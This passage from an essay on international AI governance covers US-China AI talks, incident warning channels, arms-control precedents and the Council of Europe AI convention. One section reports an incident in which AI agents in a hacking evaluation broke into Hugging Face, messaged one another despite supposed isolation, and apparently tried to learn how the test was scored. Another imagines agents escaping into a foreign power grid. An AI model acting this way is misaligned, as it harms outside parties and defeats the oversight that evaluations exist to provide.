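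But a promise of restraint may reveal nothing about a state's plans, a problem the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. In that game, even a state that intends to race scores 2 instead of 1 if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise restraint anyway. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing will hold back. If Beijing would make the promise whether or not it meant to race, hearing it should not change Washington's estimate. If Beijing would always make the promise when it meant to hold back, but only half the time when it meant to race, the estimate should rise to 40 ÷ (40 + 30), or about 57%, which is enough to make restraint Washington's better choice.

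A promise is worth more if it is awkward to make insincerely. Published, specific promises are more awkward in this way than private remarks, because officers, legislators and foreign governments can quote them when someone proposes to break them. By this standard, the Lima statement is worth more than the Shenzhen understanding. A Chinese officer who wanted to object to an automated launch system could cite Xi's published words from Lima in 2024, but nothing from Shenzhen about military operations.

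Promises can also do harm. A government that has announced "guardrails" may feel less pressure to negotiate real ones, and a vague promise can lead to disputes over whether someone broke it. If an American drone attacked a Chinese ship by mistake, China could claim a breach and the United States could answer that the attack was not "major". For nuclear launch, a vague promise still seems less dangerous than no understanding at all, but for drones and cyberattacks it is less clear which is worse.

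### From a promise to a treaty: bombs in orbit

At least one easy promise between rivals became law. In September 1962 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, said that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. A year later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the United Nations that his country was ready to agree on a ban, and President Kennedy welcomed this the next day. In October 1963 the General Assembly approved, without a vote, a resolution that welcomed the two countries' stated intention to keep such weapons out of orbit and called on every other state to do the same.

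The promise became binding in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its parties, which include the United States, China, Russia and India, promise not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth. The treaty provides no way to inspect a satellite in orbit. The superpowers accepted this largely because neither wanted the weapons much. A bomb in orbit was less accurate than a missile in a silo and harder to maintain and control.

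The Soviet Union also found a way around the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. It deployed a missile that would have travelled part of the way round the Earth before dropping its warhead, and American officials accepted that this was legal because the warhead would not complete an orbit. In 2024 the United States said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, then vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. No country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

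Other promises had large effects without ever becoming law. In the autumn of 1991, as the Soviet Union was falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases. Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. The two countries removed thousands of warheads from service without a treaty or inspectors, much faster than they could have through negotiations. But the United States later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promises, and the two countries had no agreed way to prove the accusation.

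A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launch resembles the ban on bombs in orbit in the most important respect, which is that few leaders would want to do what it forbids. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may be an exception, since it could want a system that retaliates without them. The Soviet Union built one, called Perimeter, that could pass on launch orders if its commanders were dead. According to most accounts, it still needed a few officers in a bunker to act. A treaty would have to specify whether such officers, who might never speak to a political leader, counted as human control.

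A promise covering Bessent's "major military actions" is much further from becoming law. Diplomats in the 1960s could define an orbit, and governments could track what others launched into space. Nobody has defined the difference between a major operation and a minor one as clearly. Armies also expect to gain from speed in an ordinary war, so a binding rule would require them to give up something they want.

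## Direct talks between the United States and China on advanced AI

Most of the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, are American or Chinese. A rule on these systems would achieve little unless both governments accepted it. The two governments have held formal talks on AI under Presidents Biden and Trump. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit what anyone may build.

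### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start talks on AI at their meeting in California in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led a delegation that included officials responsible for science, industry and the internet.

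The two sides wanted to discuss different things. The Americans wanted to talk about the risks of advanced systems and had said beforehand that they would not negotiate their limits on chip sales. Afterwards the White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions and said the UN should be the main forum for governing AI. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should discuss the safety of a technology with a government that was trying to keep it from them. The Americans could answer that they restricted the chips because of what the Chinese army might do with them.

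When Biden's national security adviser visited Beijing in August 2024, China mentioned in its account of the meetings that a second round of AI talks could be held at a suitable time. That round never took place under Biden. The American election was ten weeks away, and China had little reason to offer anything to an administration that was about to leave office.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

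The talks resumed as part of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI at trade talks in New York shortly before Xi visited Washington, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused on creating a channel for incidents.

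Trump and Xi approved the channel and a continuing dialogue at their summit that week. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' accounts, which match closely except in what they call the technology.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
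| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Chinese officials kept saying "AI". American officials now use "super intelligence" for AI in general, while researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A lawyer could therefore argue that a treaty covering only "SI incidents" did not apply to any system that exists today.

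The governments also see the talks differently. Trump prefers to deal with Xi directly. Three days after the White House published its account, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI globally. Guo said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

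Having finance and trade officials lead the talks helps because He Lifeng and Scott Bessent already meet regularly and can take questions straight to their presidents. But the talks now depend on trade relations, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. China suspended talks on nuclear weapons in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, so it could also suspend these over a tariff.

### Bessent's speech and the November meeting

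In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments would share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. They would also alert each other directly to serious incidents. He did not offer to slow development, and he warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

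Bessent had earlier suggested that the talks could cover procedures for dealing with AI agents that nobody can control, and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to terrorists and other non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). These subjects resemble several of the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. The scientists may have helped to put them on the agenda, though a year of alarming news about AI could have been enough. An important difference is that Bessent proposed to discuss these dangers, while the scientists wanted to forbid them.

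Chinese commentators wanted more detail. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, suggested three topics for the November talks in a post that Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It said the governments should agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should also decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what to disclose and what happens if a government fails to report. Finally, they should bring other countries into the discussion. According to the post, someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said time had been very short in September, so the two governments planned to take up specific questions in November.

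It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says that the two governments had confirmed it for the 27th and were preparing it through the trade talks, but no second source confirms the date. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month, which suggests that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen on the 19th was not that meeting. Neither government is known to have published a result. The Shenzhen conversation did produce the unwritten understanding on military AI and Trump's promise of "joint guardrails".

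### The break-in at Hugging Face

The channel might be used for incidents like one in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts AI models and data from many countries. The attack lasted from the 11th to the 13th, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI worked out only on the 20th that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

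Both companies were American, so no foreign government had to guess whether the attack was deliberate. But The Straits Times notes that OpenAI has also admitted that its agents hacked into an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, asked what would happen if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure. He could not see how either government would assure the other that it was not under attack.

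### How a warning would work

Suppose an American company's agents escape from a similar test and enter the network of a Chinese electricity company. The electricity company would probably notice first, as Hugging Face did. It would see a fast and skilful intruder using American servers and have no way to tell an escaped agent from an American spy. The developer might take a week to recognise the agents as its own, and until then the US government would have nothing to report.

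The company also has to tell its government about the break-in. California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Chinese rules give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident. Beijing could therefore learn of the break-in long before Washington, and the first call might be a Chinese accusation rather than an American warning.

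EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A treasury is not an obvious place to find people who can discuss a rogue program at any hour. The channel would also depend on each side answering the other's calls, which has not always happened. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

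If the call does go through, the American official has to decide how much to reveal.

| Information | Why China would need it | Why the United States might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The servers the agents are using | To block them | It exposes the company's systems to hackers |
| The software flaw they exploited | To repair it | American spies may be using the same flaw |
| What the model can do | To judge how bad the damage could get | It reveals the abilities of an unreleased product |
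| Whether the developer can stop the agents | To decide whether to disconnect the network | It admits a loss of control and invites lawsuits |

China would worry about showing American officials where its defences were weak. To get useful help, its engineers would have to say which machines the agents had reached and what was on them, and some of those machines might belong to the army.

Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government caught spying could blame a runaway agent. Beijing could also misread the absence of a warning. Suppose it starts with a 70% belief that a break-in is an accident, and assumes that Washington reports 90% of accidents within a day and never reports a deliberate attack. After a day without a call, the chance of an accident falls to 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.30), or about 19%. But if American companies are usually slow to recognise their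 own agents, so that Washington can report only 20% of accidents within a day, the correct figure is 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.30), or about 65%. A channel that both sides overrate could therefore make an accident look more like an attack. The governments could easily reduce this danger by telling each other how long their companies take to detect such accidents.

Bessent spoke of each side reporting incidents that involve its models, but China might not know about every incident it would need to report to the United States. Many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so a Chinese model that attacks an American hospital might be running on a server in Brazil, controlled by someone neither government has heard of. China would not know about the attack and might deny that it was responsible for reporting it. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the plan to AFP, asked whether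 an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI, or a market crash. Yuyuan Tantian's list suggests that by late September nobody had settled this.

### Chips and copied models

The United States is trying to slow China's AI development even as the two governments discuss accidents. Training and running frontier AI takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of these chips to China, saying that China could use them to modernise its armed forces and monitor its own people.

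Trump loosened some of the limits, and in December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell China its H200 chip. Bessent said in November 2026 that this was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times. He added that Chinese firms had ordered few H200s while they tried to develop their own chips, and that he thought they were probably many years behind. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling none. But NPR reports that he saw a drawback in selling none, because China would then make its own.

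Chinese companies could also get around the controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop this, and the change took effect on the day of the meeting. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Beijing has argued for years that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back China's development.

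Trump had reportedly put off even tougher limits. Asked about the split in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he told reporters it would be unwise to insult China just before arriving there. So the summit may have softened the controls slightly, but it did not stop them. China's published account of the meeting did not mention chips. It quoted Xi as saying only that the two countries should manage differences they could not resolve for now and prevent escalation.

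American companies also accuse Chinese firms of copying their models through distillation, which means collecting one model's answers and training another model on them. Distillation is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to gather more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The dispute is about permission, since companies routinely distill their own models.

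These accusations make it harder to exchange testing methods, even though Bessent presented that as an easy first step. A good test of whether a model can help make a virus contains the questions a terrorist would need answered. It also shows a rival what the testers know, and a developer who has seen it can train a model to pass it. Governments can share general advice on testing with little risk, but it is less useful.

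### Why neither government wants to slow down

Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump rejects this. He calls AI "almost completely good" and says he will not permit rules that "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". At the September summit he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Bessent also argues that staying ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

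The Chinese government talks about AI safety more readily than Trump does, but it does not want to slow AI development either. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes blocs that obstruct others' progress. A plan from August 2025 calls for 90% of the country to use AI devices and agents by 2030. Beijing sees AI as a source of growth and a way to stop depending on American technology. Xi's request in Shenzhen that AI always remain under human control is compatible with building it as fast as possible.

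China also has a reason unrelated to its values to distrust a joint slowdown. Suppose its best models are eight months behind the American ones. If both countries halved their pace of progress, China would need 16 months to reach today's American level. A slowdown would suit China better if the Americans slowed first, but American officials are unlikely to accept that. The American atomic plan of 1946 put the Soviet Union in a similar position.

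### Does rivalry make the talks empty?

One view is that rivalry leaves the talks with nothing to decide. The two governments announced a channel and guardrails without explaining what the channel is for or what the guardrails are. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, thought farm trade would be easier to make progress on than AI or chips. On this view, the talks could do harm by letting both governments look responsible while they race each other.

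The other view is that the two governments can agree on narrow exchanges because such exchanges limit neither side. A government that warns the other about runaway agents reveals some secrets and suffers some embarrassment, but it does not give up chips or any lead it has. Chan himself thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. The talks have also survived a good deal of friction, including the new chip rules and a spying dispute over Nvidia in which China called the accusations groundless.

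There is some historical support for the second view. In 1971, while still adding warheads to their missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union bound themselves to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The response to the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is an even closer parallel. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention that obliges each party to report a nuclear accident likely to affect other countries. The United States, China, Russia and India all joined.

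All four countries accept that convention as a binding rule about a dangerous technology, and it did not require any of them to close a reactor. But it had advantages that an agreement on AI would lack. Radiation crosses borders and anyone there can measure it, so a government that hides an accident will probably be caught. Governments also knew what a reactor accident was. The convention let governments choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, the accidents they most want to keep secret.

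The claim that rivalry leaves the talks without substance is therefore convincing for limits on AI, but it is premature for warnings. The two governments agreed on a channel despite their rivalry, and several of its faults are easy to fix. They could publish a definition of an incident, name an office on each side and rehearse a call. If they have done none of this after another year of summits, the sceptics will have a much stronger case.

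Moving beyond warnings would be harder. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Unlike an exchange of testing methods, a shared requirement could delay a product, and an American company would then want to know that its Chinese competitors were waiting too.

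## Separate groupings: the Council of Europe treaty, the UN dialogue and China's new organisation

Governments that share an outlook should find it easier to agree on common rules than the United States and China do. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI is a good test of this. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*. China and India did not take part.

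The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its preamble expresses a wish to cooperate with "other States that share the same values" (Council of Europe, 2024). It also calls for a global legal framework, which is hard to combine with choosing partners by their values.

### What the convention requires

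Parties to the convention must make sure their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the courts. They must assess the risks, keep records of them and, where appropriate, require tests before a system's first use. Each party must also have an independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to the other parties within two years of joining.

Suppose a welfare office uses AI to review disability payments, and the system stops one man's payments. If such a system can significantly affect human rights, the government must ensure that the office has documented how the system works, that the man gets enough information to contest the decision, and that he can complain to an authority with the power to act.

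The convention does not ban any use of AI. Under Article 16, each party considers for itself whether a particular use is so incompatible with human rights or democracy that it needs a ban or a moratorium. Two parties could reach opposite conclusions about facial recognition and both comply.

Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose the first option, and the EU will rely mainly on its own AI Act. Ukraine chose the second. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, praises the convention's flexibility but expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit its effect. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the available negotiating documents and found that the negotiators had lowered the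 level of protection during the talks.

### What the convention leaves out

Three exemptions remove most destructive AI from the convention. It does not cover matters of national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although other international law still covers them. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy.

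Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security exemption a blanket one because it covers national security work by any kind of body. A private firm that builds hacking tools for a spy agency would therefore be exempt, as the agency would. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at a European civil society group, told SecurityWeek that the convention's obligations were "overbroad and fraught with caveats", and doubted that anyone could enforce them.

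| Kind of destructive AI | How the convention treats it |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Excluded when armed forces use them |
| AI in nuclear command | Excluded |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Military and intelligence work exempt; for companies, a general duty on governments to address risks to human rights |
| Systems that escape human control | The same general duty; unreleased systems mostly exempt |

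The exception for risky testing might matter more than its drafters expected. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A lawyer could argue that the research exemption doesn't cover a test in which agents can reach other people's data, because such a test threatens privacy. But this would be an indirect way to regulate loss of control, and it would work only in countries that had ratified the treaty.

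The treaty's exclusion of defence is weak evidence about what like-minded governments would accept, because the Council's founding Statute already excluded defence from the Council's work (European Commission, 2025). The national security exemption is better evidence because the negotiators chose it. Most of these governments are democracies that say they share a commitment to human rights, yet they would not let a human rights treaty bind their intelligence agencies. Differences in values therefore can't be the only reason such agencies are hard to bind.

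### Who has joined

Twenty states and the EU have signed the Council of Europe treaty. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, shows that the United States signed on the day it opened for signature, under President Biden, and that Ukraine signed on 15 May 2025. Neither has ratified it. Ukraine added that the convention would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regained control there.

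The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 and was still the only signatory to have done so on 23 October. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Three months after that requirement is met, it enters into force on the first day of the next month. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

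The Dutch record lists no EU country as a separate signatory, presumably because the EU joined on behalf of them all. Unless more states sign, the three ratifications required from Council members must come from a group of 15 that includes Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but also Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino. The convention could therefore become law while covering very few AI developers outside the EU.

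Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article based on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two reasons for the delay in ratification. Ratifying takes parliamentary votes and legal reviews that signing does not. Governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, the regular meeting the convention would set up. The conference could not punish anyone, but over time its interpretations could narrow a government's choices while competitors stayed free. Jimoh calls the result "expressive hard law", a treaty that is binding in form but for now mainly lets governments show their support.

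The EU found ratification easier because it had already passed the AI Act, so the convention required little new legislation. If this is the usual pattern, the convention will mostly confirm laws that governments have already passed on their own.

### The UN dialogue: everyone present, nothing binding

In August 2025, by contrast, the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all 193 member states, as well as companies, researchers and civil society groups. The same resolution set up the UN's scientific panel on AI. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

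The Global Dialogue cannot make rules. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as a "non-negotiating format" in which participants exchange practices and discuss evidence. They also note that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. The General Assembly has so far provided for only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has a three-year term.

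The first session's agenda ranged from AI's economic benefits to human oversight. Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons and asked for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who talked about adoption, growth and liberty, according to Brookings. The EU's delegate wanted a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

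More than 1,500 written submissions had come in over the preceding six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Brookings does not break the governments down by income, but developing countries make up most of the UN's members and have an obvious reason to prioritize capacity-building. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Camelli and de Mooij cite a UN agency's finding that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub.

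A government without such a hub cannot build frontier AI, so it has no dangerous project to give up. It may worry a great deal about an engineered virus and still think that a data centre or a training programme would make a difference at home and a safety rule would not. Some officials may also suspect that countries with a lead in AI will use "safety" as a reason to keep it. The ranking reflects priorities, so a government that puts capacity first might still vote for a ban.

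The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests how negotiators could use this. Most of its parties agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of cooperation in developing it. A general treaty on AI might similarly offer poorer states computing power and training in exchange for accepting rules on dangerous uses. The exchange would be riskier with AI, because a model that helps a hospital laboratory study infections may also help someone who wants to cause them.

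### The World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica

China and the United States have each started their own grouping. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials say it is meant to help countries work together on innovation and help poorer ones build their own AI industries. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

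The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, rare earths and other things AI depends on. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Ten of them joined that month: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. The first project is a system to certify and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, which American officials want to test in Panama's ports.

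| Grouping | Participants | Main purpose | Legal status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Treaty, not in force |
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states | Discussion | No power to make rules |
| WAICO | 29 signatories | AI development and capacity-building | Founding agreement signed |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Supply chains | Non-binding declaration |

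An agreement to create an international organisation is normally a treaty, so WAICO may end up with a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica. But a treaty can legally bind members to pay dues and attend meetings without limiting AI. Specialists whom Brookings brought together in July thought WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and that China had so far helped other countries more by releasing free models than through diplomacy.

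The same specialists were nearly as critical of Pax Silica. Several questioned what it had to offer without a public plan and thought its funding was small for its ambitions. Many of its members wanted a promise that they would keep their access to American models. In June, the month in which the EU and Germany joined, Washington cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). EU leaders then put their dependence on American technology on the agenda of a summit in November. So interests can also conflict within a group of friendly states.

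Countries can join one great power's group without taking its side. Kazakhstan, which borders both China and Russia, belongs to Pax Silica. India signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026, although it usually avoids formal blocs and often works with China in forums of developing countries. Brookings does not name WAICO's 29 signatories, so its account does not show whether any country belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica.

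### How the summit declarations split

Since 2023, governments have also issued political declarations at a series of AI summits. The table shows whether four of the largest participants endorsed each summit's main text. For Seoul, that text is the ministers' statement.

| Summit | United States | Britain | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
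| Paris, 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Bletchley declaration warned that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Paris, 61 countries signed a text in favour of AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but the United States and Britain refused. Andrey Kortunov, a Russian political scientist writing in China's *Global Times*, took their refusals as a sign that the real divide in AI was between the "Anglo-Saxon world" and everyone else.

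Kortunov's own list of signatories weakens this claim because it includes Australia and Canada. Britain and the United States also gave different reasons for not signing. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill a promising industry, while the British government complained that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did too little on national security. Kortunov makes a stronger point when he observes that India signed the same text as China despite their quarrels, and that Europe found a compromise with developing countries.

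A year later, at a summit in New Delhi, all four governments endorsed a declaration that focused on spreading the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said there that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The two positions are compatible because the declaration imposed no binding rules.

The United States, China and India did not change their political systems between 2023 and 2026, so a clash of values cannot explain why the split between signers and non-signers changed so often. A change of president in Washington and the wording of each text explain it better. The agreement in New Delhi also required less compromise than it appears to, because the governments had moved from warnings about catastrophe to a subject that gave them much less to argue about.

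### The American case against "globalist regulation"

According to VOA, Trump objects to "globalist regulation" and to "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. The main argument is that heavy rules would delay AI's benefits for everyone, including better medicine, higher productivity and new industries. If a treaty delayed a cure by five years, people would also die because of the delay, though nobody could identify them.

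Another argument is about power. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Emmie Hine compares the AI plans that the American and Chinese governments released within days of each other in July 2025. The American plan presents AI as a race, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and proposes to cut regulation and work mainly with allies. An American official could add that a universal forum would give governments that censor their citizens as much say as those that don't, and that closed states might sign strict rules and then ignore them.

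Today's ideas about AI safety might also be wrong, as the American atomic plan of 1946 was about denatured fuel. If a treaty wrote those ideas into law, the parties would need years to amend it.

The American position is consistent with its domestic policy. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to the most powerful models before release but rules out compulsory licences. The US is therefore unlikely to accept a treaty that would require its companies to get licences.

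Trump's objection to regulation in general is weakest for destructive AI. Banning programs from ordering a nuclear launch would give up little useful technology, and such a narrow ban would not need a world regulator. The United States already belongs to treaties on biological weapons and on warnings of nuclear accidents, and these have not given the UN control of its medicine or power stations. The general objection therefore does not settle whether a specific rule would be worth having.

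### China's case for the UN

China argues that the UN is the only body in which every country has a seat, and that a few rich states should not write rules for a technology that affects everyone. It also wants richer countries to help poorer ones design, use and govern AI. Hine finds that China's July 2025 plan, which is less detailed than the American plan, combines these aims with a call for an international framework on AI safety.

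This view has considerable merit, and Chinese officials are not the only people who hold it. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that have no part in existing international efforts to govern AI. They accept that smaller clubs can move faster on technical standards, but think only the UN can produce rules that most of the world will regard as fair. A government that had no say in a rule has less reason to enforce it, and a terrorist could exploit an unguarded laboratory or data centre in any country that fails to do so.

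The UN route also suits China's interests. Many developing countries agree with Beijing that access to technology should come first, and a slow forum without binding powers would not restrict Chinese companies. Hine points out that China's talk of benefiting all humanity is hard to reconcile with its use of AI to watch and detain Uyghurs in Xinjiang. WAICO raises a further doubt, because China would not obviously need a separate organisation in Shanghai if it wanted the UN to be the main channel. Chinese officials could answer that WAICO will help with capacity-building, for which the UN dialogue has no budget.

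### Are small groups steps towards a general treaty?

The best precedent is the Council of Europe's own Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2001 with a similar group of countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Around 80 countries have since joined, many of them far from Europe, so a treaty that began in a small group can spread. But Russia, China and India stayed out. Russia, which disliked a provision on access to data across borders, campaigned for a separate convention at the UN, and the General Assembly adopted one in December 2024. Its drafters took much of the language from the Budapest Convention, but this wider treaty came two decades later, and human rights groups criticised its weak safeguards.

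The AI convention will be harder for outsiders to join than that history might suggest. Once it is in force, the Council may invite a state that did not help to draft it, but only if every party agrees. Any single party could therefore keep out China or Russia, and Ukraine could do so if it ratified. The convention allows for later agreements on specific subjects, but one on autonomous weapons would conflict with the Council's exclusion of defence.

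The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* is more pessimistic, arguing that the exemptions make a binding UN treaty look unlikely. This seems plausible for a broad treaty covering security agencies and companies everywhere. It is less convincing for a narrow rule on weapons, because the Council was never a place to negotiate one.

Camelli and de Mooij want to merge the scattered efforts into one framework with annexes, including one on how to test frontier AI. They say that work on climate change, migration and health advanced only once governments brought their efforts together in this way. Nuclear arms control is a counterexample, since governments agreed separate treaties on tests, then the spread of weapons, then launchers. And the 2018 global agreement on migration is not binding, so a single framework does not guarantee binding rules.

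For frontier AI, which countries join a treaty matters much more than how many. The UN panel estimates that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty among the other 191 UN members would cover only about a tenth of it. Those countries matter more for autonomous weapons and pathogens, which need far less computing power.

Pax Silica and WAICO look more like substitutes for a general treaty than steps towards one, since neither has limits on AI that a larger group could later adopt. Pax Silica may also remove a reason for the United States and China to bargain. Hine notes that China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths and that Nvidia has 92% of the market for the main type of AI chip, so each country can hurt the other's industry. In 2025 this leverage helped produce a deal in which Washington allowed sales of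 one model of Nvidia chip and Beijing relaxed its limits on rare earths. If Pax Silica gives its members other sources of minerals, and Chinese firms learn to make their own chips, both governments will have less to bargain with.

Separate groupings may do their most lasting damage through technical standards. Some specialists at the Brookings meeting thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents. If companies on each side spend years building products to pass their own side's tests, negotiators of a later treaty will have to get one side to change its products or find a way to compare the two sets of results.

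## Draft treaties on superintelligence and how compliance could be checked

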